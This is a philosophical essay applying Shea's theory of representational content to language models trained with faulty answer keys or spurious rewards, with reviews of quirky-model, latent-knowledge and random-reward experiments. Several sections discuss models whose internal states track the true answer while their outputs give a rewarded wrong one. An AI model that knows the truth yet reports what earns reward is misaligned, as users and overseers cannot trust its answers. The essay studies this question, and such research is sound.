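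Human feedback has a weakness too. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) defend the view that language models represent the world, but they acknowledge an obvious reason for doubt, which is that training directly favours plausible or pleasing text, not truth. Raters who believe a false answer will reward it just as they would a true one. Truth affects the reward only through what raters believe, much as the true sum affects a verifier's reward only through the answer key.

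### The frog, the fly and the answer key

Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem in frogs. A passing fly casts a pattern of light on the frog's retina, which makes certain cells in the eye fire. The frog shoots out its tongue and catches the fly, and the meal helps the frog survive and breed. The firing could represent any link in this chain. It could also represent a little black thing, if every little black thing that moved past the frog's ancestors was a fly.

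Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together. Shea replies that selection is a causal process and that only one of the properties was a cause. Frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was small and black. He rules out the pattern of light because it helps explain the frog's success only through its link to flies. He also rules out "something that promotes fitness", which merely restates what we want to explain. This leaves *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, and Shea thinks such a simple system may not distinguish between them.

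The reward for a sum also comes at the end of a chain of steps. Someone works out the sums and enters them in a key, the network gives an answer, and a checker compares the two and issues the reward. This reward might stabilize giving the true sum, giving the answer in the key, or producing a string that the checker accepts. If the key and the checker are both accurate, the same answer meets all three descriptions every time.

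In the carry-dropping key, the listed answer can differ from the true sum. A carry is needed for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, so if all pairs are equally common, the true sum counts as wrong on 45% of problems. Of the 23 two-digit problems whose true sum is 42, the key lists 42 for nine and 32 for the other fourteen. A faulty checker can also accept a string that differs from the listed answer. The off-by-one checker that Gupta and Joshi report would accept 12,001 where the key lists 12,000.

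Shea's treatment of the frog suggests a way to choose what counts as success, although he doesn't apply it to verifiers. "Earning reward" is like "promoting fitness", because it restates that training favoured the answer without explaining why. "Producing a string that the checker accepts" is hardly better if accepting a string just means issuing the reward. We have to say which feature of the string made the checker accept it. With a working checker, the feature is that the string matches the key, whereas with Gupta and Joshi's checker, for large numbers, it is that the number is within one of the number in the key.

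On this reasoning, rewarding the network according to the carry-dropping key stabilizes its tendency to give the listed answer. The true sum can't explain why the network earned a reward for answering 32.

But this reasoning may rule out too much. Even when an answer key has no errors, the true sum explains the reward only in combination with the fact that the key lists true sums. If that makes the sum's role mediated, then no network trained with an answer key acquires the task of giving true sums, however accurate the key. To avoid this conclusion, we need to show how the sum itself helps explain the reward.

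### Whether a sum can explain a reward

A fly can feed a frog, but most philosophers who believe in numbers think that numbers have no location and cause nothing. If only causes can help explain a reward, it seems the number 42 cannot help explain one.

Shea does give number a role in explaining reward when he discusses how animals compare quantities. Suppose an animal chooses between two collections of objects and gets a larger reward for choosing the more numerous one. Because the experimenter has made the reward depend on number, Shea is confident that the animal's behaviour responds to number and that its internal states represent it. But the number here is a property of a collection of physical objects, and there need not be any collection of 42 objects when a network is given "27 + 15".

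Arithmetic can still help to explain physical events. If someone packs 27 eggs and then another 15 into boxes of six, they fill exactly seven boxes because 27 + 15 = 42. The sum explains this result even though it didn't physically move any eggs. If a verifier tipped 27 beads and 15 beads into a tray, counted them, and rewarded the answer that matched the count, the sum would explain the reward in much the same way as the number of objects explains the animal's reward. By contrast, a checker with a stored key rewards whatever answer the key lists for 27 + 15, so if someone changed the entry from 42 to 32, it would reward 32.

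The sum may also help explain the rewards when they come from several sources. Shea thinks that good causal explanations pick out patterns that hold across many events. He also says that an animal's number states are more clearly about number because it uses them in many different situations. Suppose a network gets its rewards from several answer keys, an adding program and a group of human graders, all of them accurate. We could explain each reward by its particular source, but the pattern common to all of them is that the network gave true sums. This makes it reasonable to say that training stabilized giving true sums, and the case is stronger than it would be for a network trained with only one key.

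The carry-dropping key fits a different pattern, addition without the carry. If a program that adds this way produced the key, the operation explains why the key lists 32. Arithmetic then helps to explain the reward, though the operation is not ordinary addition.

None of this will persuade someone who thinks arithmetical facts have no place in causal explanations. They would say that even a perfect verifier stabilizes only the production of certain strings. Shea's theory can't settle the disagreement, because he assumes, as he thinks other sciences do, that there are objective facts about what explains what.

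### When design and feedback disagree

The designers of the addition network wanted true sums, and Shea's definition allows design as well as feedback to provide a task function. He says that task functions with different sources may "pull in divergent directions", and that a system can have different contents relative to different functions. He gives the example of a glow worm used as a light-sensitive switch to turn on the heating after dark, a task that evolution never gave it. In the addition network, 42 would be a success and 32 a failure by the designers' purpose, but the reverse by the feedback.

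Design has a lesser status in Shea's theory, however. A designer's intention is itself a mental state with content, so it can't help explain where content comes from. Shea includes design in the definition because designed systems behave like the others, then sets it aside. Only the feedback is relevant to what the network's states represent independently of anyone's intentions.

Robustness is also a problem, because the definition requires it even of designed outcomes. A network trained on the carry-dropping key from the start has never reliably given the true sum when there is a carry. Read strictly, the definition implies that giving true sums is not one of the network's task functions, whatever its designers wanted.

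One of Shea's own examples seems to point the other way. He describes a guided missile that always misrepresents its location and so reliably lands a kilometre north of its target, and he wants his theory to count this as an error. But if the missile had the fault when it left the factory, it has never robustly hit a target. One could reply that the design is sound and this missile is defective. That reply is less convincing for a trained network, because nobody designed its weights. Its developers wrote a training procedure and supplied a key, and it isn't obvious that this amounts to designing a network to add.

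Shea doesn't say whether design or feedback should prevail when they conflict. He does say that content explains most when the sources of function agree, so we should expect it to explain less about a network whose verifier rewarded different answers from the ones its designers wanted.

### A long correct stage and a short faulty one

Suppose a network trains on a million problems with an accurate answer key, then on ten thousand with the carry-dropping key, and ends up answering 32 to 27 + 15. Reasoning models are trained in roughly this way, first at length on text in which most sums are right, then with a verifier that may have flaws.

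By "very modern history", Shea means that recent learning can establish a task function without support from older history. He doesn't say that recent learning cancels the functions a system already has, and he allows that a system can have a task function it can no longer perform. Giving the true sum could therefore remain a task function after the second stage, in which case the answer 32 would be a success by one standard and a failure by the other.

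Shea appealed to history to explain the system's present dispositions. The ten thousand recent problems explain why the network now answers 32. The million earlier ones explain why it has an ordered number structure and, if it still forms the 42-state on this problem, probably explain that too. Each stage explains a different part of what the network does, so no single period may count for the whole network.

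The length of a stage matters less than whether the network settled on a new answer. Shea notes that an animal can sometimes learn from a single episode, but he also says that a stabilized function must once have been an attractor in a broad sense, meaning a state that the system's interactions with its environment tend towards. If the faulty stage ends while the network still answers 42 six times out of eight, it has not yet settled on 32. It had settled on 42 by the end of the first stage, so the older function is the better candidate.

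Shea's discussion of reaching suggests a further complication. People wearing goggles that shift what they see 15 degrees to the left initially miss when they reach for a target. With practice they hit it again, and when they take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction until they readjust. Their movements change twice, but the feedback favours touching the target throughout.

Switching from one key to another could be like putting on the goggles. If the accurate key stabilized giving the listed answer, the faulty key stabilizes the same thing, and the network has only adjusted how it does it. The two stages conflict only if the first stabilized giving true sums, which is more plausible if the network had learned from several independent verifiers. Williams would say that a language model's first stage stabilized writing probable text, so the change is from giving likely answers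 to giving accepted ones.

Shea's account of development gives some support to the first stage. He observes that new representations often represent whatever caused them to develop. For example, after briefly meeting someone, a person can recognize their face, and the brain state behind this new ability represents the individual who caused it. In earlier work on artificial networks, he found that training produces clusters of internal states, which he takes to represent properties of the examples that caused them to form. If the 42-state formed while the network was being rewarded for answering 42, that is a reason to think it represents 42.

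Shea says this often happens, and explains it by stabilization's role in fixing content. Later feedback could still change what a state represents, because Shea's point is not an additional rule that fixes content when the state forms. The point also gives less support to 42 as the state's content if the network had the faulty key from the start. Suppose such a network formed the 42-state on all 23 two-digit problems whose true sum is 42. While the state developed, the network would have been rewarded for answering 42 on nine of them and 32 on the other fourteen.

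## How Shea's theory settles a disagreement between structure and reward

In Shea's theory, a correspondence determines what a state represents only if it is also part of the causal explanation of how the system came to succeed. He calls this requirement convergence. It rules out some candidate contents that would qualify if structure or success were considered alone.

Suppose a species of frog evolved its tongue strike by catching just three species of fly. Going by natural selection alone, the frog's state could represent *a fly of species A, B or C*. But the state correlates with all three only because they are flies. Shea therefore thinks the list is a poor candidate for what the state represents, while *fly* and *flying nutritious object* fit both the correlation and the evolutionary history.

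### Contents that fit the processing

Many systems work in several steps, and the reward may depend directly only on the last one. Shea describes an animal that learns to catch moving objects. Some cells in its visual system respond to the colours of small patches and others to their motion. Later cells combine the two and track the motion of a whole object. The animal gets its reward because it reaches to where the object is going, and the colour of a patch plays no part in that explanation.

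In a reply to the philosopher Frances Egan, Shea explained how the earlier cells get their content. Neighbouring patches of the same colour probably belong to one object, so the colours and local motions together make it likely that the object is moving in a certain direction. The earlier cells drive the later ones in a way that matches this relation, so the contents "march in step" with the processing, as Shea puts it. The earlier cells represent colour and local motion because these explain how the later cells track the object.

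Different parts of a system therefore usually have different contents. Shea treats this as a soft constraint, since two parts of a visual system can both represent where an object is. But when a stage of processing has several possible states with different effects, giving them all the same content leaves out part of the explanation. Each of the frog's cells triggers a strike at a different spot, so each represents a fly at that spot rather than just a fly somewhere nearby. An addition network could likewise have one state that represents 42 and a later one that represents 32 without contradiction.

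The requirement that contents fit together also limits indeterminacy. In one experiment, monkeys watched moving dots and had to report either the main colour or the main direction of motion, depending on a cue. One state in the monkey's brain might represent that most of the dots are red, or that red is the predominant colour of the display. Another state, which responds to the cue, might represent that the reward will depend on the colour of most dots, or on the predominant colour. Shea accepts that nothing may settle which reading is right, but we must use the same reading for both states, because mixing the two readings would explain the monkey's choices badly.

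### Imperfect correspondences

The definition of structural correspondence so far requires an exact match, but real correspondences are rarely exact. Suppose a certain delay between the firing of two place cells corresponds to a distance of 1 centimetre. If the two places are roughly 1 centimetre apart, Shea says the correspondence holds approximately on that occasion.

Once we allow approximation, many slightly different mappings from delays to distances become candidates. To compare them, Shea would measure how closely each mapping held on each occasion that shaped the rat's behaviour, then add up the results. He wouldn't automatically choose the most accurate mapping, because he wants the degree of accuracy to match how far the behaviour led to the feedback that stabilized it. He uses accuracy only to choose among candidates that already figure directly in the causal explanation of success.

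This leads to what he calls an evidential test, which estimates how much more often the system would succeed if a candidate correspondence held more accurately, and how much less often if it held less accurately. The correspondence whose accuracy makes the most difference is a good candidate for the content. Williams's proposal to push a language model's internal structure towards one candidate and then towards a rival is a practical version of the same idea.

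Shea applies the test to an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, in which people transformed one bird silhouette into another by changing the lengths of its legs and neck. Distances between patterns of brain activity matched distances in the space defined by these two lengths. People would do somewhat better at the task if their brain activity matched leg length alone more closely. A closer match to both lengths would help more, and a closer match to the overall size of the picture would hardly help, so the test picks out the two lengths together.

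The test provides fallible evidence about content but does not define it, and it can favour a correspondence that usually fails. For example, prey animals often bolt at harmless noises, so their alarm state is a poor sign of a predator. But its match with predators keeps them alive, so that match makes the most difference to success.

### The predator at 30 feet

Christopher Peacocke described a creature that always represents a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away. This makes it run faster, which helps it survive. If such a creature is possible, a state can be false every time and still do what natural selection favoured, which is awkward for any theory that bases correctness on past success.

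Shea replies that the state's content depends on what else the state does. If fleeing is the only behaviour it controls, nothing gives it the content *20 feet*. The creature fled at the speed that best balanced effort and safety for a predator at 30 feet, so the state correctly represents a predator at 30 feet.

He compares this with decision theory, where we can use a person's choices to infer how likely they think various outcomes are, provided the choices obey some basic principles. The inferred probabilities cannot be systematically out of line with the choices, because different choices would have led us to infer different probabilities. A mismatch is possible only if we have a second source of evidence, such as what the person says they believe.

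Suppose the same state that makes the creature flee also makes it throw a stone that lands 20 feet away. Shea agrees that this could give the state a different content. He allows that a state can have two conflicting contents when it leads to behaviour by two routes and different circumstances stabilized each route. But he doubts that Peacocke's creature would evolve both behaviours together. Selection more probably shaped only one of them. If it shaped only fleeing, the state correctly represents the predator as 30 feet away, and the throw falls short.

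Signals with two contents are not unusual. The worm *C. elegans* has a reflex that pushes back when something presses on its front, and the signal that drives the worm forward also cancels this reflex. On Shea's reading, the signal carries an instruction to the body to move forward and information to the reflex circuit that the worm is doing so. These two contents agree, unlike those in the stone case.

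Peacocke's creature belongs to a wider debate about reliable misrepresentation, which Mendelovici (2016) describes in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* as getting things wrong in the same way all the time. Mendelovici thinks some theories of content, including teleosemantics, have a serious problem because they cannot allow for clean cases of it. Marc Artiga defends teleosemantics in *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics* (2014). According to Mendelovici, Artiga agrees that the theory cannot allow for clean cases but denies that this counts against it.

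Shea's theory allows for frequent and predictable errors, such as those of a prey animal that bolts at every noise. The animal's state is still sometimes right, and those occasions explain why the animal has it. On his account of simple systems, a state with a single use can't be wrong every time, because if it were never right, nothing would give it the content that would make it wrong.

A simple number case works the same way. Suppose a key lists every answer ten too low, and a network trained on it always passes through the state we have labelled 42 before answering 32. If the state has no other use and no other connection with numbers, "42" is only our label, and the state represents 32. No single relabelling of the states will fit the carry-dropping key, because its answers are ten too low on some problems and correct on others.

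### Four networks trained on one key

The carry-dropping key lists 32 for 27 + 15, but it lists the correct sum, 39, for 27 + 12. If all pairs of units digits are equally common, the key is right on 55% of problems.

We can tell which number a network's state lines up with on 27 + 15 by comparing that state with its states for problems on which the key is accurate. It lines up with 42 if it is the same as the state for 30 + 12, and with 32 if it is the same as the state for 20 + 12.

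Consider four networks that have trained on this key:

- The *subtracting network* forms the state for the true sum, and its readout then takes away ten if there was a carry.
- The *column-adding network* has a reshaped structure, so that it goes directly into the state for the listed answer.
- The *plain adding network* forms the state for the true sum and gives that number as its answer.
- The *bypassing network* also forms the state for the true sum, but it produces its answers by a separate route that adds the columns without carrying.

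| Network | State matches true sum | State matches key | Answer earns reward | Reward depends on the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting | 100% | 55% | 100% | Yes |
| Column-adding | 55% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Plain adding | 100% | 55% | 55% | Yes |
| Bypassing | 100% | 55% | 100% | No |

Shea's theory gives very different verdicts on the subtracting and bypassing networks, even though both have the same three percentages. An observer who recorded their number states and rewards, but never intervened on the states, could not tell them apart.

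### An apparent conflict

In the subtracting network, the state corresponds to 42, but the network is rewarded for 32. Following the processing shows that structure and success only appear to disagree here, although the running example was meant to produce a real disagreement.

The 42-state cannot tell the readout what to answer on its own. The network passes through it on 30 + 12 as well, where the key lists 42. So there must be a second internal state that registers whether the units digits add up to ten or more. If *s* is the number the first state stands for, and *c* is 1 when there is a carry and 0 when there isn't, the readout computes

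answer = *s* − 10*c*.

On 27 + 15, this gives 42 − 10 = 32. If the first state represented the listed answer, 32, the same readout would give 22. So the processing makes sense only if the first state represents the true sum, 42.

Another reading also gives the right answer on every problem. It takes every sum state to stand for ten less than its label, so that the 42-state represents 32, and says that the readout adds ten when there is *no* carry. This reading runs into trouble if the network represents 27 and 15 in the same structure and combines them there. The states for those numbers would then represent 17 and 5, whose sum is 22, but the network would reach the state that stands for 32. As with the monkey's two states, we can't change one content without checking the others. If the network represents the numbers to be added in some unrelated way, this argument fails and the alternative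 is harder to exclude.

Another objection is that the true sum plays only a mediated part in explaining the reward, because the network is rewarded for giving the answer listed in the key instead. The explanation needs a link from the true sum to the listed answer, but the subtracting network carries out that link itself, as a step in its computation. In the frog's case, the link between small black things and food is a regularity in the frog's surroundings, which the explanation has to add. Shea says that the steps of a computation can depend on one another in this way, as long as each state directly tracks its own condition. The colour cells do the same when they contribute to tracking an object's motion.

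The evidential test leads to the same conclusion. If we adjusted the number states to match the key on every problem and left the rest of the network alone, the readout would still subtract ten whenever there was a carry. It would answer 22 to 27 + 15, and the network's reward would fall from 100% to 55%.

So the earlier state represents 42, the later one represents the answer 32, and both are correct. The network computes the right sum and then converts it into the answer that earns the reward. This conversion corrupts the sum only relative to what the designers wanted.

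### A structure that fits the key

The column-adding network involves even less of a puzzle. Its structure mirrors an operation, but the operation is addition without the carry.

For example, the network could represent units digits on a circle with period 10, where each unit is 36 degrees. The digit 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. They add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2. If the network represents the tens digits separately, it adds 2 and 1 to get 3. It doesn't carry the 1 from the units to the tens, so the result is 32.

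Here the structure and the reward both support 32 as the content. If we adjusted the states to match the true sums, the network would lose its reward on every problem with a carry. The network represents 27 + 15 correctly by the standard it was trained on, even though its answer is wrong in ordinary arithmetic.

Some indeterminacy remains, because the state could represent either the result of adding without the carry or the number listed in the key. If the key contains no other errors, these are the same on every problem. The state is then correct on one reading whenever it is correct on the other, so it matters little that the theory doesn't determine which reading is right.

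### A structure that plays no part

The bypassing network forms a state for the true sum on every problem but doesn't use that state to get its reward. If we scrambled all its number states, its answers would still match the key every time. On Shea's theory, these states get no content from the addition task, so they represent neither 42 nor 32.

The network may have used the structure early in training, and the separate route may have developed with its help. Shea considered something similar when Elisabeth Camp suggested a different way rats might use place cells. In her version, the rat keeps a list of pairs of places it has travelled between. Place cells that fire together may have determined which pairs went on the list, but the rat plans its routes from the list alone. Shea agrees that this would not support his claim that co-activation represents closeness, because helping to build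 a mechanism is different from being used by it.

The number states could still have content if the network used them for something else, such as judging which of two sums is larger. Without such a use, the question of whether they represent 42 or 32 has no answer. Cummins would disagree, because he thinks unused structure can have content.

### When both candidates fit every reward

The plain adding network is the hard case. It forms the 42-state on 27 + 15, answers 42, and earns nothing.

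Training need not eliminate such a network. Under the scoring method that Gupta and Joshi describe, each answer's score depends on how it compares with the network's other answers to the same problem. If the network never outputs 32 for 27 + 15, all its answers score zero, none is above or below average, and training on that problem does not change the network. For 27 + 12, an occasional slip such as 38 scores worse than 39, so training continues to reinforce 39. The network could therefore go on adding correctly for as long as it never gave the key's wrong answer to 27 + 15.

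The first question is which number the 42-state stands for. Of the problems that produce this state, the network has been rewarded only on those for which the key lists 42. The record of rewards therefore supports 42, as does the structure.

Some of the network's states have never led to a reward. Adding two-digit numbers to get a total from 190 to 198 always requires a carry from the units, so the network's answer never matches the key. Like the silent place cell, the states for these sums still get their content from their place in the structure.

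It is still unclear what the network represents *about* 42. The state might correctly represent that the sum of 27 and 15 is 42, or incorrectly represent that 42 is the listed answer. Both kinds of content have been correct every time the network has earned a reward.

Shea's rule about approximation does not decide between the listed answer and the true sum if the problems with a carry had no effect on the network. Shea measures accuracy over the occasions that helped to shape the behaviour, so only the problems without a carry would count, and on those the state matched both every time. Over all the training problems, the state matched the true sum every time and the listed answer 55% of the time, exactly as often as the network earned a reward. If all the problems counted, and accuracy should match the record of success, the listed answer would be the better candidate.

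The evidential test does separate the listed answer from the true sum. If the state matched the listed answer on every problem, the network's reward would rise from 55% to 100%. The state already matches the true sum perfectly, and matching it less often on problems with a carry could even increase reward. One could object that this change would turn the plain adding network into the column-adding one, so the test identifies what would be useful to represent, not what the network represents now. But the same objection would apply to the prey animal, since an alarm state that responded only to predators would also belong to a different detector. Shea therefore can't accept the objection for the network without giving up the test for the prey animal.

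A stronger reason for caution is that the test's result depends on what we count as success. The test favours the listed answer if giving that answer is the network's task. But if training stabilized giving the true sum, moving the network's states towards the key would reduce its success from 100% to 55%, and the same test would favour the true sum. We therefore need to determine the task function before we can use the test to determine the content.

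The task function is hard to apply to this network, because Shea requires the same outcome to be both robust and stabilized. The network robustly gives the true sum, but the verifier rewards the answer listed in its single key, which the network gives only when there is no carry. Shea notes that the circumstances in which a system produces an outcome robustly usually overlap with those in which the outcome was stabilized. For this network, they overlap only on problems without a carry. One could limit its task to those problems, but then answering 42 to 27 + 15 would be neither a success nor a failure, even though the verifier withheld the reward.

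The network's processing gives some support to the view that the 42-state represents the true sum. The network reaches this state by combining 27 and 15 the same way it combines 30 and 12. This step is valid on every problem if the state represents the sum, but goes wrong 45% of the time if it represents the listed answer. Shea could reply that a step can be useful without always working. For example, it is useful to infer that neighbouring patches of the same colour belong to the same object, even though they sometimes don't.

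Shea's own priorities favour the listed answer. He puts the causal explanation of success first, and with a single stored key, the listed answer is what causes the reward. This reading also fits his view that misrepresentation explains failure, because the network fails on exactly the problems where the state misrepresents the listed answer. If the state represented the true sum, the network would fail on 45% of problems despite representing their sums correctly. Shea allows for such failures when an action is carried out badly or the environment is unfavourable. But here the readout works perfectly, and the key has stayed the same throughout training.

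Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that the theory has no objective way to make such choices. The frog's state has equally real correlations with flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. In Egan's view, we prefer the correlation that explains the frog's success without mentioning further facts because we like simple explanations. If Egan is right, whether the plain adding network represents sums or listed answers depends on what we want to explain.

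Shea replies that "unmediated" refers to what caused the behaviour to become established. An object's volume may vary with its mass, for example, but only the mass tips the scales. This reply works well for the listed answer, because we can change an entry in the key and see the reward change. It works less well against the true sum, because nobody can change what 27 and 15 add up to and see whether the reward changes.

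Egan also thinks that talk of content is only a convenient gloss. Once we know what a state correlates with and how the system processes it, saying what it represents explains nothing further. The plain adding network is a good case for this view. We know how often its state matches the sum, how often it matches the key and how the network produces its answer, but we still disagree about whether the state is correct.

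Shea accepts some indeterminacy, but he can't treat this case like the choice between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, because those two contents nearly always agree about whether the frog has made a mistake, while the two contents for the plain adding network disagree on 45% of problems. On his account, richer systems should have more determinate contents, so one way to make progress is to ask what else the network uses its number states for.

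Suppose the network also learns to say whether a sum is greater than 40, and a different verifier checks these answers by computing the true sums. For 27 + 15, the network compares its 42-state with its state for 40, answers yes, and earns a reward. If the subtracting network learned this second task, no conflict would arise, because both of its tasks would use the same state to represent the true sum. Shea prefers a single content of this kind when it explains several uses together. In the plain adding network, however, the two verifiers reward different things, as with the creature that both flees and throws stones. If the faulty key makes the listed answer the standard for the addition task, the 42-state is correct when the network compares 27 + 15 with 40 and incorrect when it answers the sum.

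## When a faulty verifier rewards wrong answers

A network trained on a faulty answer key might change its readout (the subtracting network), reshape its number structure (the column-adding network), keep adding correctly and lose reward (the plain adding network), or get its answers without using the structure (the bypassing network). Researchers have trained models on wrong answers and on meaningless rewards, but they have rarely examined the models' number states afterwards. Most of the evidence therefore narrows the options without showing which one occurs.

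### Alice's sums and Bob's sums

The earliest relevant experiment used fine-tuning without reward. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models, using twelve sets of questions, to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in a question and to make a systematic error when the name Bob appeared. In the addition set, the model judges whether an equation is true. It is trained to accept 27 + 15 = 42 when the name is Alice, but when the name is Bob it should accept only the real sum with its first digit raised by one, so it should accept 27 + 15 = 52 and reject 27 + 15 = 42.

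Mallen and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input, to separate true from false statements in Alice's questions, and applied them to Bob's. The probes' outputs mostly matched the facts. They would have matched Bob's answers if the internal states had tracked only the answer the model was about to give. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 92% on the addition set. When trained only on easy questions from Alice and tested on hard ones from Bob, it still recovered 75%.

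The probes worked best on the middle layers, and in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. We would expect this if the model first classified the equation correctly and then converted the result into Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues had considered this possibility in advance, calling it the "Chameleon" hypothesis, and it closely resembles the subtracting network. But probes trained on Bob's answers also tended to keep predicting Bob's answers when applied to Alice's questions. The models may therefore have computed both answers every time and used the name to choose between them.

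A model could make Bob's error without computing the true sum. It could raise the first digit of 27 and compute 37 + 15 = 52. A probe could still find the true judgement, because Alice's questions require it, but the model wouldn't use that judgement to produce Bob's answers.

On Shea's theory, the true judgement has content whether later layers convert it or ignore it. The model needs the judgement to answer Alice's questions correctly, and training favoured those answers, so this use fixes what the state represents. The same state is therefore also correct when it occurs in one of Bob's questions. But in a network trained only on Bob's questions, a state that later layers ignored would have no other use to give it content.

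These probes detect whether an equation is true, not which number the model has computed. To examine the number structure itself, we would need to intervene on it. Suppose a model is judging one of Bob's equations for 27 + 15, and we replace its internal state for 42, the true sum, with its state for 43. If it then accepts 53 instead of 52, it derives Bob's answer from the true sum, as the subtracting network would.

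Mallen and colleagues did try simpler interventions. They reflected the model's state across a plane perpendicular to a probe's direction, which roughly swaps *true* for *false*, and checked whether the model's answers to Bob's questions changed. Using the difference between the average states for true and false statements as the direction affected the answers much more than using the directions found by logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe. But the effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best.

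Mallen and colleagues trained most of the quirky models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. When they trained every weight instead, the best probe's recovery on hard questions fell from 76% to 69% in the models they compared. This modest drop suggests that some of the separation between true judgement and wrong answer may come from the training method.

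### Information that the model may not use

Later work has looked for correct information behind wrong answers in other tasks. *MechELK* (2026) adds a causal check to probing, meant to separate the model's knowledge from accidental correlations. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. A medical study from the same year gives more reason for caution.

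Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient cases to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these cases, 144 contained a hazard that needed urgent attention, and the model's written answers identified 65 of these (45%). Probes on the model's internal states separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%, where 50% is chance. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-point gap between internal knowledge and output.

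The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the 98.2% measures how well the probe ranks cases, whereas the 45% is the share of hazards that the model flagged. The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a doctor had written the case would score about 83%.

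Even if the probe did detect the hazards, the model may not have used the information. Basu and colleagues tried to correct its answers by adding to its internal state a vector taken from the difference between hazards it had caught and hazards it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. They also identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards and raised the top 20 to the levels typical of correct detections. This changed none of the model's answers, but doing the same to random features also changed none, so the intervention may have been too weak.

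*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns in general terms about what researchers can conclude from the presence of information in a network. On Shea's theory, a hazard signal that the model never uses, like the bypassing network's 42-state, represents nothing. To find out whether the model uses the signal, we would need to remove it from cases that the model gets right and see whether the model starts to miss them.

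### Better scores from random rewards

The experiments so far changed models' outputs by training them on chosen answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning instead, and found that for some models the reward hardly seemed to matter. This complicates the expectation that reinforcement learning would offer a clearer case because its reward defines which answers succeed.

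Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, was trained with five different rewards and tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. It scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority | Those that matched the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
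| Incorrect | Those that matched a wrong answer the model had most often given | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer presented in the requested form | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something that the Qwen model already did before training. It often wrote a Python program and then made up the output, because it couldn't run code. It did this on 65% of the test problems and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. After training with any of the flawed rewards, it wrote code about 90% of the time or more. Even without training, starting its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points.

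Random rewards favor good and bad answers equally on average, yet they led the model to write more code. To explain this, Shao and colleagues point in the 2026 revision of their paper to clipping, a rule that limits how far a single update can change the probability of an output. They show that under random rewards clipping has a net effect, which tends to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to do. When they turned clipping off, the model's scores no longer rose consistently but drifted up or down by chance.

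Others dispute this, and Gupta and Joshi describe two rival explanations. The first is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh test, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends the second explanation, that stronger models gain from random rewards because fewer of their rewarded answers are wrong. In this account, clipping has too small an effect for the model to learn from and mainly makes its outputs more predictable.

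The size of the gain is also disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that a model said to have improved at reasoning should at least outscore the same model given a few worked examples in the prompt and no extra training. Since one sentence about Python raised the score by 15 points, a good part of the gain may come from a low starting score.

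*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of memorized tests by generating new arithmetic problems. It compared two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the model had begun to train on more selective material. Both versions then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written those answers, the later version's score rose from 13.5% to as high as 80%, while the earlier version's rose from 2.5% to no more than 9.5%. The amount of wrong work that earned reward was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference.

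These were the best of 16 runs, and the average gains were only 4.5 and 0.6 points. Random rewards sometimes helped a lot but usually didn't.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with strings of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the model's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one run. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. During the successful run, the model saw no arithmetic problems and received no sign of which answers were right. Mao and colleagues conclude that such training brings out abilities that a model already has but doesn't fully use.

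### Whether reward still fixes the task

Even if random rewards can improve a model's arithmetic, reward can still determine what counts as success under Shea's definition of a task function. With random rewards, right answers were reinforced no more than wrong ones, so their consequences can't explain why they became more common. They spread by chance, as a trait can in a small population, and a trait that spreads this way doesn't acquire a function. If the model has the task of giving true answers, that task must come from its earlier training.

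The model's later success in Mao and colleagues' best runs may well be due to rewards that some good answers happened to earn. But Shea requires the contribution to be systematic, and the rewards in these runs did not depend on whether the answers were right.

The objection applies more strongly to the common practice of inferring a model's task from whatever improves during training. *Spurious Rewards* shows that accuracy can rise even when the verifier ignores the answers, so a rise alone doesn't show that the verifier stabilized right answers. To show that a reward stabilized an outcome, researchers need a comparison run in which the reward doesn't depend on that outcome. For example, if a network began to answer 32 under the carry-dropping key, they would need to check whether it also did so under random rewards.

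The incorrect reward is a harder case, because it did depend on the answers. The model was rewarded only for repeating particular mistakes, yet it got better at other problems. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the model was still being rewarded for mostly sound reasoning. Rewarding wrong answers may also have worked like a format reward, since the model had to present a usable answer to receive any reward.

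These wrong answers were also miscellaneous, so no simple alternative to correct mathematics would produce them all. The carry-dropping key, by contrast, follows a single rule that a network can learn. This difference matters for content because the number states could correspond to the operation that rule defines instead of to addition. Gains from incorrect rewards are therefore poor evidence that a network would keep adding correctly under the carry-dropping key.

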